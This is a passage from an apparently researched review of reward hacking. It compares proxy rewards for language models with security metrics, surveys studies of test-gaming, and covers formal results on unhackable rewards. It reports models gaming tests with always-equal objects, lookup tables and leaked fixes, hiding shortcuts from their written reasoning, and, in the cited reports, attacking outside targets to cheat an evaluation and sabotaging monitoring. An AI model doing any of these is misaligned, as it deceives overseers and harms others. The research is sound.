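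To prevent this, Wu and colleagues reward code that a trained model judges secure, but reduce the reward if its length differs greatly from what the original model would have written. They also reward code with a structure similar to the original model's. On the same test, this raised safety to 74 percent and the score for working code to 39 percent. Length and structure are themselves proxies for working code. The evidence for the structure term is mixed, since removing it made the code work less well but slightly improved a combined measure of safety and function.

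On average, the model that judges security misses about a fifth of vulnerable code, and about two in five of its warnings are wrong. Wu and colleagues still prefer it to conventional scanners, which were slower and less accurate in their tests and recognise only a fixed set of flaws. Code may therefore pass a scan only because the scanner does not cover its flaws.

A scanner may also find nothing because the programs do too little. In a small pilot, *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) based 40 percent of the reward on a security scanner for Python. The scanner found no problems in any of the 80 programs tested, although only 29 were valid Python and only one passed any functional test. Every program therefore got full marks for security, and the security score could not distinguish good code from bad.

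Running an attack provides stronger evidence than inspecting the code. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, compared the two methods on 600 code changes. Inspection missed 4.6 percent of the changes that an attack could exploit and flagged 18.3 percent of those it could not. But each attack tests for only one kind of weakness, so a failed attack does not rule out others.

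## Human approval and automatic tests as rewards for language models

Developers train language models in general on the same two kinds of reward as the secure-code experiments used: another model's verdict and the result of an automatic check.

### What each reward stands for

A reward model stands for what people want from an answer, which usually means that it is true, useful and safe. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a number, $r$, and training adjusts these numbers until they predict people's choices. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ at

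$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

People should prefer $A$ 73 percent of the time if it leads by one point and 88 percent of the time if it leads by two.

The reward can diverge from the goal because people sometimes prefer a wrong answer that sounds authoritative, and because the reward model sometimes mispredicts what people would prefer. Some developers replace the people with an AI judge, which is cheaper. Wang and colleagues point out that the reward then doesn't account for anything the judge overlooks.

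An automatic check is a proxy for a correct solution. For code, it is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For mathematics, it may compare the final answer with a known one. Wang and colleagues object that these rewards are narrow, although people often assume they are hard to game because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. A check on the final answer ignores the reasoning, so a model can get full marks for a lucky guess backed by a fabricated argument. Unit tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include.

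### A large model in place of the humans

Testing how far developers can trust a reward model requires people's opinions of a very large number of answers, which are expensive to collect. In their 2022 OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

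The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's gold score is zero, these curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

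The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, or about 6 nats. They then tested it on up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats, so its fit beyond 1,000 answers was a prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Reward models did better when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

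Independent, normally distributed error alone cannot explain the fall. Kwa and colleagues later found mostly light tails, so error that depends on the goal is a more likely cause than heavy-tailed error. Gui and colleagues' reassuring results for 32 answers cover only 2.5 nats, much less than the range Gao and colleagues tested.

Using a gold model also makes the problem simpler than it is in practice. The gold model always labelled the same pair the same way, whereas people disagree with each other and make mistakes. It was also built in the same way as the reward models trained on its labels, so it may have shared some of their errors. The gap between a reward model and what people want could therefore be larger than the gap the experiment measured between two models' scores.

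### A reward that favoured goblins

A reward can also favour something that nobody thought to check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit in the company's commercial models of putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in late 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent.

With a later model, staff noticed that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI had trained the models with a reward meant to encourage this playful style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets staff examined, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the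 same task.

Training applied this reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy. Yet mentions of the creatures also rose without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI explains that reinforcement learning does not confine a habit to the setting where it was rewarded, and that the habit can grow if developers reuse the model's answers as training examples. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, and its training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

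The mentions of goblins did little harm, and an unusual word is easy to count. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident answers, overconfidence could spread in the same way, but a search for particular words would not find it. Wang and colleagues list length, flattery and politeness among the features that models exaggerate because reward models tend to favour them.

### Tests that accept the wrong code

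*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines how often tests reward code that does not do what the user asked. The audit, first released in June 2026 and revised in November, covers trajectories that other researchers had already used to train a coding model. A trajectory is a record of everything an AI agent did while attempting a task. Each task here was to repair a deliberately introduced bug. Those researchers kept a trajectory only if the agent's patch passed the tests, so the tests served as the reward.

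Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference fix. In 19.4 percent of cases, the two behaved differently on an input that the bug report described. This is an upper limit on the share of wrong fixes, because many of the differences were harmless, such as listing results in a different order. An AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 6.9 percent of the 873 patches to be wrong. With a second AI reviewer, both rejected 6.4 percent of the patches and at least one rejected 10.5 percent. No human checked these verdicts. Rajan left out patches that matched the reference fix, about 7 percent of the total, so the rates for all accepted patches would be slightly lower.

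Some of the wrong patches were written to fit the tests. One made an exception for the exact case the test checked, and another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table. Others were incomplete, including one that left a login service no longer requiring an encrypted connection or checking signatures. In a second set of training data, 16.7 percent of the patches Rajan compared behaved differently on an input from the task description, and the AI reviewer judged 5.4 percent to be wrong.

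The number of tasks found to have weak tests depends on which model is trying to get past the tests. Rajan asked two models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference patch for 22.4 percent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more capable model, averaged 57.8 percent. The figures fall to 8.2 and 21.8 percent when only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report are counted.

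Tests can also reject correct code. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from the same set, in which at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model trained on such tasks may have to guess what the tests check for, even when it has solved the problem.

It is less clear how much weak tests harm a model's abilities. Rajan makes no claim about this but cites an experiment on short programming problems where the effect on new problems was only 0.20 percentage points.

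### Copying the solution

Correct code that passes every test is not always evidence that the model can write it. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models on several kinds of task at once, including adding features to existing software. In one early run, the model used leaked copies of the solution in 12.33 percent of all attempts at these feature tasks, and in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a reward.

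The second figure is much higher because few trajectories earned any reward. The two percentages together imply that at most 29 percent did. The tasks were hard, and a similar model had failed all eight attempts on 83 percent of them during screening. Copying therefore supplied a large part of the reward the model was learning from.

The copies were in places the researchers had overlooked. In one feature task, the model found the finished code in a folder left over from building the software and copied it. In a bug-fixing task, it retrieved the official fix using a command that displays past changes to a project.

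More thorough tests would not have prevented this, because the copied code worked. Passing the tests was supposed to show both that the code worked and that the model could write it, but a model that copied leaked code could pass without being able to write it. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaked copies and protected the test files from tampering.

They also had trouble with an AI judge that helped grade office tasks such as handling email and calendars. One trajectory got full marks even though the system had rejected the model's tool commands as malformed 90 times in 144 turns. Two training steps later, the system rejected commands in 94.3 percent of turns, and the reward on these tasks collapsed. Lenient grading had lowered the score as well as the quality of the work, because the model could not finish its tasks without using its tools.

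### Learning the gap before exploiting it

A model may learn what its tests miss long before it exploits those gaps much. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on programming problems with incomplete tests that had three known weaknesses. One was that a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. A separate, complete set of tests measured the goal but did not affect the reward.

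At regular points in the training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions. They asked it whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong solution might get through. Two other AI models scored its replies. For their main model, which has 14 billion parameters, each ability passed a set threshold well before cheating became common:

| Training step | Development |
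|---|---|
| 27 | The model can often judge whether a solution is correct |
| 47 | It can often predict whether the tests will accept a solution |
| 103 | It can often explain how a wrong solution would pass |
| 164 | At least a quarter of its own solutions pass the tests by cheating |

The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86 percent. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent, much like the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The fall began before outright cheating was common, because the model first moved towards solutions that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones.

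The model's explanations changed too. At step 40, it defended 82 percent of a fixed set of cheating solutions as correct. By step 200, it defended 14 percent of them and acknowledged that 74 percent were wrong. A misunderstanding of the task could therefore explain the early cheating but not the late cheating.

The answers to these questions also helped predict cheating. Some versions of the model cheated less than 5 percent of the time but had high scores on the questions. Twenty steps later, they cheated 37 percent of the time. Versions that started out cheating 15 to 30 percent of the time but had low scores were cheating only 25 percent of the time by then.

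The researchers then changed the reward partway through training. When they fixed two of the three weaknesses, the model switched to the remaining one, which accounted for 85 to 91 percent of its cheating. When they rewarded it on the complete tests instead, cheating fell from 40 to 3 percent, but its answers to the questions hardly changed. After 80 steps, they brought back the incomplete tests, and cheating became common again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

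Beigi and colleagues note that a model can use this knowledge to write solutions that satisfy both the tests and the task, but they also have evidence that it contributes to cheating. When they removed the patterns of internal activity associated with all three abilities, cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61 to 59 percent. They chose the weaknesses in the experiment in advance, so the order and timing may differ when a model has to discover its own.

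### Whether more capable models cheat more

Comparisons between models give conflicting answers. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects several of them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI:

- Cursor, a company that makes coding software, found that more capable models generally hack more, except among OpenAI's GPT models.
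- ImpossibleBench, a test of whether models exploit flawed coding tests, showed the same trend, except among Anthropic's Claude models.
- SpecBench, which uses long coding tasks, showed the opposite, with less hacking by more capable models.

Differences in task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. Rogero cites another benchmark in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. A more capable model needs a shortcut less often on a given task, but it can also find shortcuts that a weaker model would miss. If developers then give it harder tasks, it could cheat either more or less often than the weaker model did.

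Rajan's experiment isolates the ability to find shortcuts, because both models had instructions to look for them. The more capable model found far more. By contrast, when Gao and colleagues optimised language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against reward models, the larger one gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. However, these models were small by current standards and could not reason at length about how to raise their scores.

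The evidence is clearer that methods of cheating have become more elaborate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. On METR's standard software tasks, it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested the same way. According to Rogero, METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

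Telling a model not to cheat may have little effect. In METR tests from June 2025, the rate of hacking was 80 percent both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95 percent when the instructions asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

### Penalising the mention of shortcuts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can often, but not always, detect cheating by reading it. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, the model openly justified the hack in its reasoning in 72 percent of cases. But Beigi and colleagues found that about a third of the knowledge of exploits they uncovered through direct questions was missing from the model's written reasoning.

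*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during one training run. The model was therefore penalised for mentioning shortcuts as well as for taking them. Shortcuts that it openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement.

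Google gives this case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts are useful evidence as long as training neither rewards nor penalises them. If they lower the reward, a model can improve its score by leaving them out, which is easier than solving the task properly.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, along with several other targets. Rogero reports that the models were apparently trying to cheat on the evaluation, so a score meant to measure their abilities had become their goal.

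Learning to cheat may also change how a model behaves when there is no test to pass. Beigi and colleagues asked each saved version of their coding model questions unrelated to programming, designed to reveal harmful or deceptive tendencies. Versions that understood the weaknesses of the coding tests better also gave more bad answers, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Both measures rose during training, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. The understanding came about 45 steps earlier, but this does not prove that it caused the bad answers.

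Researchers at Anthropic reported a similar spread of misbehaviour in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to hack their rewards became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage AI safety research. Training the models on human feedback then removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested them only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

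## How far the parallel between security metrics and reward functions holds

NIST's old password rule gave extra credit to "Password1", and coding tests have accepted patches written to fit the tests. The likeness between such cases suggests an argument:

1. A security metric and a reward function both replace a property that is hard to observe with one that people can count.
2. People then reward someone, or something, for a better count.
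3. Improving the count is often cheaper than securing the property.
4. Under pressure, therefore, both measures come apart from their goals.

If the parallel holds, reward designers can learn from decades of bad security metrics. But the similarity may be superficial. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) raises the same possibility about failed proxies in many fields.

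### Testing the premises

Security is harder to observe than most training goals. Herley argued that no number of years without an incident shows that a system is secure. By contrast, anyone who watched the CoastRunners boat could see that it was not racing. For many training goals, the only obstacle is the time and effort needed to check them.

It is as hard to tell whether a reward function has a flaw that training will find as it is to tell whether a network is secure. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, which sets out the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contrasts bridge design with computer security. A bridge designer needs to find one design that stays up, while a security designer needs one that defeats every attack an opponent could think of. Reward designers face a similar demand, because no policy that training could reach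 should score well without serving the goal. A reward function therefore resembles the network being defended as well as the security metric, because a model can exploit flaws in its own reward function, whereas attackers don't break into a company through its click rate.

Rewards also work differently in the two cases. A manager who gets a bonus for a low click rate presumably wants the bonus. Training only makes behaviour that scored well more likely, and the AI researcher Quintin Pope warns against inferring a desire from that. In his view, language models predict text without wanting to, much as water runs downhill but never digs a lakebed deeper to get lower. The argument still holds, since it requires only that the measure affects which behaviour continues.

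Security metrics and reward functions differ in how directly they shape behaviour. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives subjective ratings of the risk that an AI system will exploit a second model that helps to train or check it. The risk is high if the second model supplies the reward, but low to medium if it only audits the result, because the system then gets no reward for fooling it. Some pressure to fool the audit remains when developers use it to decide whether to stop a training run. Most security metrics are closer to the audit, since managers look at the number and then decide what to change.

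Improving the count without fixing the bug is not always easier than fixing it. In Rajan's cheating experiment, the model's instructions normally showed the start of the true fix and told the model to avoid it. When Rajan left it out, 31 percent of the passing patches were the true fix, compared with 4 percent when the model could see it. If a bug is small, repairing it may be the shortest way to pass the tests.

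Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three leading models to find shortcuts through 1,968 command-line tasks. An AI judge classed a quarter of the 4,848 passing attempts as honest solutions. The models managed to cheat on 323 tasks, or 16 percent. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, gives 22 percent for what appear to be the same recorded attacks, probably because it counts overlapping tasks differently. On most tasks, either no shortcut existed or the models failed to find one. A minority of weak tasks can still do damage, because a habit that earns reward in one setting can spread to others, as the goblin habit did in OpenAI's models.

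In a University of Bonn (2023) interview about *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, one of the researchers says they found a common principle: using a proxy creates pressure that pushes it away from the goal. But this pressure need not make the proxy useless. A firm whose internal targets led it to make unusable products would go out of business, and its managers know this. That restraint is weaker in security, where a firm with a poor metric may go years without a breach. In AI training, it is missing unless developers supply it, for instance by comparing the reward with separate tests.

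### Where the two cases differ

Harm from a security metric usually takes two steps by different people. A manager sends staff an easier phishing test, and the click rate falls. Later, an attacker who is unaware of the metric sends a harder phishing email. A model in training can take both steps itself, by finding wrong code that passes the tests and submitting it. Nobody has time to notice the gap between the tests and the goal before the model exploits it.

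This makes rewards more fragile than metrics, but an attacker can be more dangerous than a policy. Attackers look for whatever benefits them most, so they can turn a small neglected area into the loss of a whole network. Training pushes a policy towards whatever scores well, which in OpenAI's case was only goblins. The harm from a flawed reward therefore depends on what happens to score well.

Staff can also ignore a silly target. Someone who thinks a phishing exercise is pointless still doesn't want criminals to have the company's files. The boat learned only from its reward, so it had no separate reason to complete the race. This contrast isn't absolute, though. The insurance clerks in Kerr's example went along with a bad measure, and language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before they receive any reward. Even when instructed to cheat, the model in Rajan's experiment labelled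 one of its patches a "minimal true fix".

Training on rewards may erode that advantage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws at a rate of 0.6 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning. This is only one pair of models, and the survey treats the difference as suggestive. The result is consistent with the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, whose model got better at recognising cheating solutions as wrong while it produced more of them.

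Training also tries far more options than an organisation does. Suppose one approach in 100,000 exposes a flaw. A team that tries 50 approaches a year at random has a 0.05 percent chance of finding the flaw that year. A training run with a million attempts should find it about ten times, and will then repeat the approach that exposed it. But people don't search at random, and someone who understands a rule may find its flaw immediately.

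In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier expects AI systems to exploit loopholes in social, economic and political systems too, at "unprecedented speed, scale, and scope". But an AI can't begin to optimise until someone has put the rules, the goal and the feedback into a form a computer can use, according to another piece on his website, *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021). That is easy for chess but hard for most office work. The requirement is looser now that language models can read rules in ordinary prose, but training still needs a score. Speed also helps defenders, since developers can attack their own reward function thousands of times before they train on it, which no company could do with its staff.

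### The dispute over the security mindset

People disagree most sharply about whether anything in training should be treated as an opponent. Engineers mostly ask how a design could work. Schneier uses the term "security mindset" for the habit of asking how someone could make it fail, and Yudkowsky thinks AI design needs this mindset even when nobody is attacking.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about $10^{2400}$ possible inputs. If $10^{100}$ of them make the program misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might. The dialogue's security expert says the adversary matters less here than "the optimization part". Any process that selects for unusual results can reach states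 the designer never imagined.

The expert also distinguishes the security mindset from ordinary paranoia. A paranoid programmer who fears that someone will steal a file of passwords encrypts the file and hides the key. A programmer with the security mindset does not rely on the file staying secret and stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that even the system cannot turn back into the password. A thief who gets the file still has no list of passwords. A reward designer with the same attitude would try not to rely on the agent failing to find something.

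Arbital grants that an AI "should not be an adversary" if all goes well, but calls this a large "if". It also argues that people are reluctant to search hard for faults in their own designs. One example is the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that the aim of compressing sensory data better would motivate an AI to do science and make art. The AI could score far higher on that measure by setting up sources that sent it encrypted strings of zeros and then revealed the key.

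Pope thinks security is the wrong model for machine learning. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a neural network, or double its size, and it will often still work, whereas comparable changes would ruin a cipher. Pope's main objection is that security measures face people who adapt, so a defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none. A training method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time should stay about that reliable, because the learning algorithm will not change itself to defeat the method. Pope accepts that users attack finished models and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but wants developers to concentrate on not creating one. *useful does not mean secure* describes a similar view held by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah thinks security is necessary against powerful adversarial optimisers, but that people can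 choose not to build them.

In an online exchange, one critic agreed with Pope that the training algorithm is not trying to trick anybody. But the critic argued that the algorithm searches for a program that scores well, and that this program may be an adversary, so developers need the security mindset when they choose what to train on. They still disagreed about how often ordinary choices go wrong. The critic thought most objectives would miss the narrow target of an aligned AI. Pope pointed to the progress developers had already made with large models, which learn from human text how to generalise sensibly from limited instructions.

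Pope's 99 percent refers to how often a method produces a good AI. A reward function that is right about 99 percent of attempts is much less reassuring. Suppose a model spends 1 percent of its attempts on an exploit that always earns the reward, and the rest on honest attempts that succeed one time in five. If each round of training reweights the two approaches by the reward they earned, the exploit accounts for 5 percent of attempts after one round, 20 percent after two and 56 percent after three. The model does not need to plot for its behaviour to resemble an attacker's. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of three gaps in their tests, their model moved to the third.

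*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that training rewards a system for exploiting its reward model, even if the "adversary" is a simple optimisation process. Better average performance may not be enough protection. A Go program that plays better than humans lost 97 percent of its games to an opponent trained to exploit it with less than 14 percent of the computing power. Pope's view is more persuasive where training does not optimise hard for a flawed score. FAR.AI rates training by imitation of human examples as low to medium risk.

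Pope also observes that security researchers can tell when they have broken something, whereas alignment researchers tend to argue about what a result means. Rewards for checkable tasks are closer to security here. For example, if a patch passes the tests but doesn't fix the bug, anyone can find that out by running the program.

### What reward designers can borrow

Security engineers write a threat model, which states what a system protects, against which threats and under what conditions. It also states what the system does not protect against. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, think AI researchers pay too little attention to these exclusions. They would like the exclusions to be complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether the design covers it.

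*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) includes a statement of this kind for a scoring system. The agent can read the task's files, use tools and write files that a program then scores, and it may come across other task-related information. The benchmark covers exploitation of the scoring machinery but excludes whether models behave differently because they know they are being tested. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, a report of reward hacking should also give the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, whether the agent could inspect the scoring code, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed.

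Testing against an opponent who adapts is also standard in security. In Zhong and colleagues' version, one AI model tries to pass a task's check without doing the task, and a second repairs the check. A third attempts the task honestly, and the repair is kept only if this attempt passes. The cycle then starts again with the repaired check. Without the honest attempt, the second model could stop all cheating by writing a check that nothing passes. On KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics chips, the researchers saved money by using a single known solution instead of a third model. The repairs blocked a legitimate technique that this solution did not use.

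The loop reduced a stronger model's success rate at cheating from 76 percent to zero on KernelBench, where every task shares one checking program. On Terminal Bench, where the tasks are more varied, the success rate fell only from 39 to 17 percent.

Zeng and colleagues went further by moving the check to a separate environment that the agent cannot alter, and then running a similar loop with a weak model. They tested the result on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5, the most successful attacker, as shares of its attempts:

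| State of the check | Cheats with check hidden | Cheats with check readable | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Moved, then repaired once after up to 15 successful attacks | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Moved, then attacked and repaired repeatedly | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Repeated repair worked better than a single repair based on a batch of attacks, because later attacks tested the earlier repairs. Dropping the single repair's safeguards for honest solutions made it stricter. Cheating when attackers could read the check then fell to 72.5 percent, but only 83 percent of honest attempts passed. All the attackers were told to cheat, so the cheating rates measure how weak the checks are, not how often a model would cheat unprompted.

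The column for readable checks is based on an old rule of cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, and Claude Shannon later restated this as "The enemy knows the system being used". By that standard, even the best of these checks performs poorly. Moving the check more than halved cheating when the model could not read it, but made almost no difference when it could. A developer who tested only with the check hidden would have greatly overestimated how much moving it helped.

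### Whether hiding a metric protects it

The same figures could support secrecy, since Opus 5 cheated about five times as often when it could read the final check. Hall and colleagues agree that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main defence and to how it keeps outsiders from finding and reporting flaws.

Hall and colleagues think metrics may be a special case. Once people know a metric, they can aim at it, so publishing an AI system's objective could make the system less useful. They know of no good analogue in security research. That seems right about ciphers, which encrypt just as well after publication, but security metrics have this problem too. A phishing exercise measures very little if staff know which email is coming, and a developer who knows the one attack in an acceptance test can write a patch that stops only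 that attack. Kerckhoffs's rule suggests a compromise, because it lets the users of a published cipher keep a secret key that they can easily change. A company could likewise publish how it runs phishing exercises but keep next month's email secret.

Secrecy protects a reward less well during training, because a model can infer the rule from the scores it receives. The CoastRunners agent learned to circle in a lagoon for points without being given the game's scoring rules. Hiding a check works better when a model encounters it only once and cannot learn by trial and error.

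*Strategic Classification* (2015) notes that fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping scoring rules secret, especially in credit scoring. But applicants may guess at a hidden rule and game their guess, as Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) point out in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. They define the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error that results from hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming, and give a condition under which this price is positive and publishing the rule is better.

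*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ sets the weighting. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the bound can be ten times as high, but it is a worst-case guarantee and a poor guide to the usual number of mistakes.

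*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that a decision-maker who uses some randomness should hide it from a pure adversary but reveal it to people whose responses are predictable, because doing so makes it possible to steer them. A model in training fits neither description well, because it will predictably move towards a higher score but its developers may not know how.

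Hiding a reward also makes a system harder for outsiders to examine. Hall and colleagues warn that nobody can fully analyse a system from a description that omits its objective, and that outsiders looking for bias need to see what the system optimises. Developers could publish their scoring method and show the individual test cases only to auditors. They would still need tests that do not rely on secrecy, because Opus 5 cheated the original Terminal Bench checks in 70 percent of attempts even when the checks were hidden from it.

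## What makes a proxy aligned with a goal

Hiding a bad reward does not remove the incentive to attack it, so developers also need a way to tell good proxies from bad ones before they optimise them. The obvious approach is to check whether the proxy and the goal have been correlated so far.

### Correlation and the behaviour nobody saw

Suppose a system can behave in four ways:

| Behaviour | Value to people | Proxy score |
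|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 4 |

If people have only seen A, B and C, the correlation they observe between the proxy and the goal is exactly 1. But a system that maximises the proxy will choose D, the worst of the four. More data on A, B and C would not reveal the problem.

Seeing D occasionally hardly helps. If one observation in 1,000 is D and the rest are divided evenly among the others, the correlation is still 0.99. It falls to 0.89 if one in 100 is D, and to −0.2 if D is as common as each of the others. Correlation averages over the behaviour people happened to observe, whereas an optimiser searches for the highest score, however rare the behaviour that earns it.

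### A proxy that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a much stricter standard, under which no change of policy may raise the proxy while lowering the goal. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the total proxy reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average and $J_G(\pi)$ the total true reward. The proxy and the goal are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

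$$J_M(\pi') > J_M(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_G(\pi') < J_G(\pi)$$

A proxy is unhackable if it and the goal never rank two policies in opposite orders. It may still give the same score to two policies that differ in value, because a tie is not an opposite ranking.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot would choose the attic over the other two rooms together, which are worth more to the owner. A reward that ignores differences in value can also be unhackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable, because the robot would choose the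 attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over the kitchen.

These results assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, even the reward for the attic and bedroom fails. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the goal. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 and the goal falls to 1.

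Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a goal unhackable if no change of policy raises the total reward under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions where an agent may use any random policy, this holds only if one of the two is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same total, or if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If neither condition holds, some small shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and an agent can make that shift by changing how it randomises its actions.

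Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not help, because both restrictions still leave room for small shifts in every direction. But Skalse and colleagues prove that for a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, every goal has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. For the four behaviours above, scores of 1, 2, 2 and 0 would work, since they tie B and C but do not reverse the order of any pair. The original scores would also be safe if the system could not do D.

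The theorem implies that a reward for a narrow task can be hackable. A reward for washing dishes, for example, is also a proxy for everything else the owner cares about, such as not flooding the kitchen. It is hackable because it does not rank policies in the same order as those wider concerns.

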